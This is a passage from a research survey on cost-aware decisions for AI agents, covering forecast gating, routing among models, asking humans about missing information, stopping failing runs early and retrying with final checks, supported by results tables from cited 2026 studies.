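After fine-tuning on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost every time. When the prompt gave no accuracy figure, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The calculation is simple enough for ordinary software, so it is safer to have software compare the forecast with the threshold. Getting a good forecast is still difficult. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the forecast shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. With a stated threshold of 63%, an agent that overstates its chances by 35 points would attempt tasks with a true chance of success as low as 28%.

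### Four policies and what they need

A forecast can serve several purposes, and each requires different information.

| Policy | What it needs | What it can save |
|---|---|---|
| Gate before the start | Calibrated forecasts on both sides of the threshold, and estimates of V, L, c and h | The whole cost of a failed attempt |
| Route among models | Forecasts of success and cost for every model, and a cheap model that solves many of the tasks | The price difference on tasks the cheap model can do |
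| Stop midway | A cheap monitor that recognises failing runs and rarely stops successful ones | The rest of a failing run |
| Check at the end and retry | A reliable check on finished work, and time for more attempts | The damage from unnoticed failures, but not the cost of failed attempts |

The contracts test the first policy on short tasks. Hathidara's results on selective execution partly test it on household tasks, using confidence from the first three steps. Researchers have tested the other three policies more directly on multi-step work.

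### Routing among models

Lugoloobi and colleagues chose among five options for each maths problem: two models with 7 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings. An activation probe for each option forecast its chance of success. The router then picked the option with the highest value of:

forecast − λ × cost

The cost is the option's average on the training problems, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ determines how much the router cares about it. These are the results on the MATH problems:

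| Choice | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS, low reasoning | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| GPT-OSS, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| GPT-OSS, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Perfect knowledge | 95.7% | $6.37 |

With λ at 0.1, the router was as accurate as the high setting and cost 69% less. But most of that saving required no forecasts, because using the medium setting for every problem would have cost 71% less than the high setting and lost only 0.6 points of accuracy. With λ at 0.2, the router cost 12% less than the medium setting and was 0.3 points more accurate.

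The benefit also depended on the problems. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, the router matched the best model's accuracy for about a third less money. On GSM8K, it had no clear advantage over always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was one of the cheapest models and as accurate as any other. Milios and Pal's small scout model produced savings of a similar kind. All these results are for single questions.

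For multi-step coding, trying a cheap model first can replace a forecast. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) used recorded runs on 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks to simulate a system that always tries the small GLM-4.7-Flash first. If it fails or runs out of time, the much larger GLM-4.7 starts from scratch. They compared this cascade with a router that used human experts' difficulty ratings to send hard tasks straight to the large model.

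| Policy | Tasks solved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 71.2% | 2,585 |
| Small model first | 73.4% | 2,160 |
| Router with true difficulty ratings | 73.4% | 2,122 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that coding agents may not need complicated routers, since the router saved 17.9%, only slightly more than the cascade's 16.4%. But the router was a limited test of forecasting, because the ratings it used have only three levels and the small model solved just 36% of the medium tasks it was sent. A router that could forecast the small model's own success would waste fewer attempts.

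The cascade also relied on the benchmark's tests to detect when the small model had failed, and a user with a new bug usually can't rely on such tests. The researchers describe the time limit as the routing signal, but the best limit was two hours, the longest any run could last, so the tests must have triggered many of the escalations. The cascade doubled the average time per task, from 42 to 85 minutes.

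In *SWE-Router*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) have a cheap model explore for a few turns. A predictor then reads the record and decides whether to continue or switch to an expensive model. They argue that similar bug reports can require either fixing a small typo or changing several modules, so any router that sees only the report is limited. They also prove that reading the early steps can never make an ideal router worse. In practice, those steps cost money and the router must learn to interpret them.

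### Handing over to a person

An agent may also need help because the instructions are incomplete. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask for it on 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks. They added three to five obstacles to each task, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory instructions. The agent could ask a simulated person, who gave the missing information only in response to a relevant question. The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts, and the share of obstacles they asked about.

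| Model and task type | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Obstacles asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, coding | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4, coding | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
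| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coding | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The agents asked about obstacles more often than the fall in solved tasks suggests, because missing a single obstacle was enough to fail. An agent with a 61% chance of asking about each of four obstacles would ask about all four only 14% of the time. Still, every model missed most of the obstacles in the coding tasks, and between 43% and 74% of the questions asked on those tasks were irrelevant, depending on the model.

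A check made before the agent started work would have missed most of these obstacles. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task's description but not explore the database, the share of obstacles it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. Its pass rate improved, and the improvement carried over between the two types of task. This is evidence that agents can learn when to seek information, but it doesn't show that they can learn to recognise tasks beyond their ability.

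### Stopping midway

A monitor can stop a run that seems likely to fail. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, derive a condition for this to lower the cost per solved task:

g > m + r

Here g is the share of running costs that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and r is the share of runs that would have succeeded but that the monitor stops. If stopping avoids 20% of the running costs and monitoring adds 5%, the monitor must stop fewer than 15% of the runs that would have succeeded.

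Liang and colleagues' monitor, StopLoss, uses small language models trained on finished runs. It reads the last three actions and their results after the fifth step and every third step after that. They compared it with large general-purpose models that read the same text, measuring AUROC among points in the runs where spending was similar.

| Monitor | Benchmark and agent | AUROC | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
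|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StopLoss | Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.62 | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.63 | 91.8% | 20.2% | +116.8% |
| StopLoss | Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 95.7% | 32.3% | +34.7% |
| StopLoss | Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.61 | 72.2% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| StopLoss | Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 91.6% | 19.8% | −30.6% |
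| Claude Opus 5 | Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 95.3% | 31.1% | −26.5% |

On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5 was the best judge of Sonnet's runs but still lost money, because it avoided 16% of the running costs while its checks added 45%. *StopLoss* could save money with a much weaker signal because each check cost about $0.00024.

However, a monitor can reduce the cost per solved task while stopping many runs that would have succeeded. On SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss stopped 28% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs, although the researchers had set its threshold to stop at most 5% in the calibration data. Total spending fell by about 45%, judging from the figures. With the values in the worked example and a reliable final check, the monitor would save about 2 points per task in running costs but lose about 11 by handing over tasks that the agent would have completed. Such a monitor suits someone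 who has more tasks than they can afford to attempt and can spend the savings on the others, but not someone who needs every task done.

Reported savings from other systems are moderate. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Shi and coauthors that cut the number of steps by 13 to 26%, and a system by Wang and coauthors that cut token use by 15 to 20% by stopping and restarting weak runs. Closer supervision can cost more than it saves. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), scoring five possible actions at every step shortened runs from 46 to 36 steps and raised the share of solved tasks from 75.5% to 76.0%, but multiplied total cost by 2.32.

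Instead of abandoning a run, an agent can hand it to a stronger model. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, compares handing over now with finishing the work. If the stronger model succeeds with probability q, handing over costs γ, an error costs L, and each of the n remaining steps costs κ, the agent should hand over when:

p < q − γ/L + nκ/L

With q = 0.9, γ = 10, L = 100 and κ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.90 when 100 steps remain and 0.80 at the end. It falls because handing over saves less work when fewer steps remain. The agent can also work for a few more steps to gather evidence, so the best threshold before the end may be lower than this formula gives.

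Shaikh proves that the loss from imperfect decisions depends on how well calibrated the estimates of p are. In a first test, a code model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion partway through its answer. At equal cost, this worked better than deciding after the answer was complete. But the theory assumes that each step provides independent evidence about the outcome, so that the estimates steadily improve. The search agents' confidence did not meet this assumption.

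### Checking at the end and retrying

With a good final check, an agent can try again after a failure, much as the search agents improved their answers by restarting. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies a system that releases the first answer that passes a check and sends the task to a human expert if none passes within a set number of attempts. Allowing more attempts can increase the share of tasks the system handles without help but does not guarantee better quality.

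Suppose, for example, that an agent has an 80% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 2% chance on the other half, and that the check catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With one attempt per task, the system releases answers to 49% of the tasks, and 76% of those answers are right. With up to four attempts, it releases answers to 81% of the tasks, but only 62% are right, because each new attempt at a hard task usually produces another wrong answer that might pass the check.

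Even with a perfect check, not every retry is worthwhile, because each failure is evidence that the task is hard. In the same example, the chance of success is 41% on the first attempt, 15% after one failure, and 5% after two. With the values from the worked example, an attempt is worth making only if it has at least an 8% chance of success, so the agent should hand over after two failures.

Retries help less on long tasks than they would if attempts were independent. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests agents on 69 software projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that build on the agent's earlier code. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 18.5% of the projects on an average attempt and 31.9% at least once in four attempts. If each attempt had an independent 18.5% chance of success on every project, four attempts would have solved 56%.
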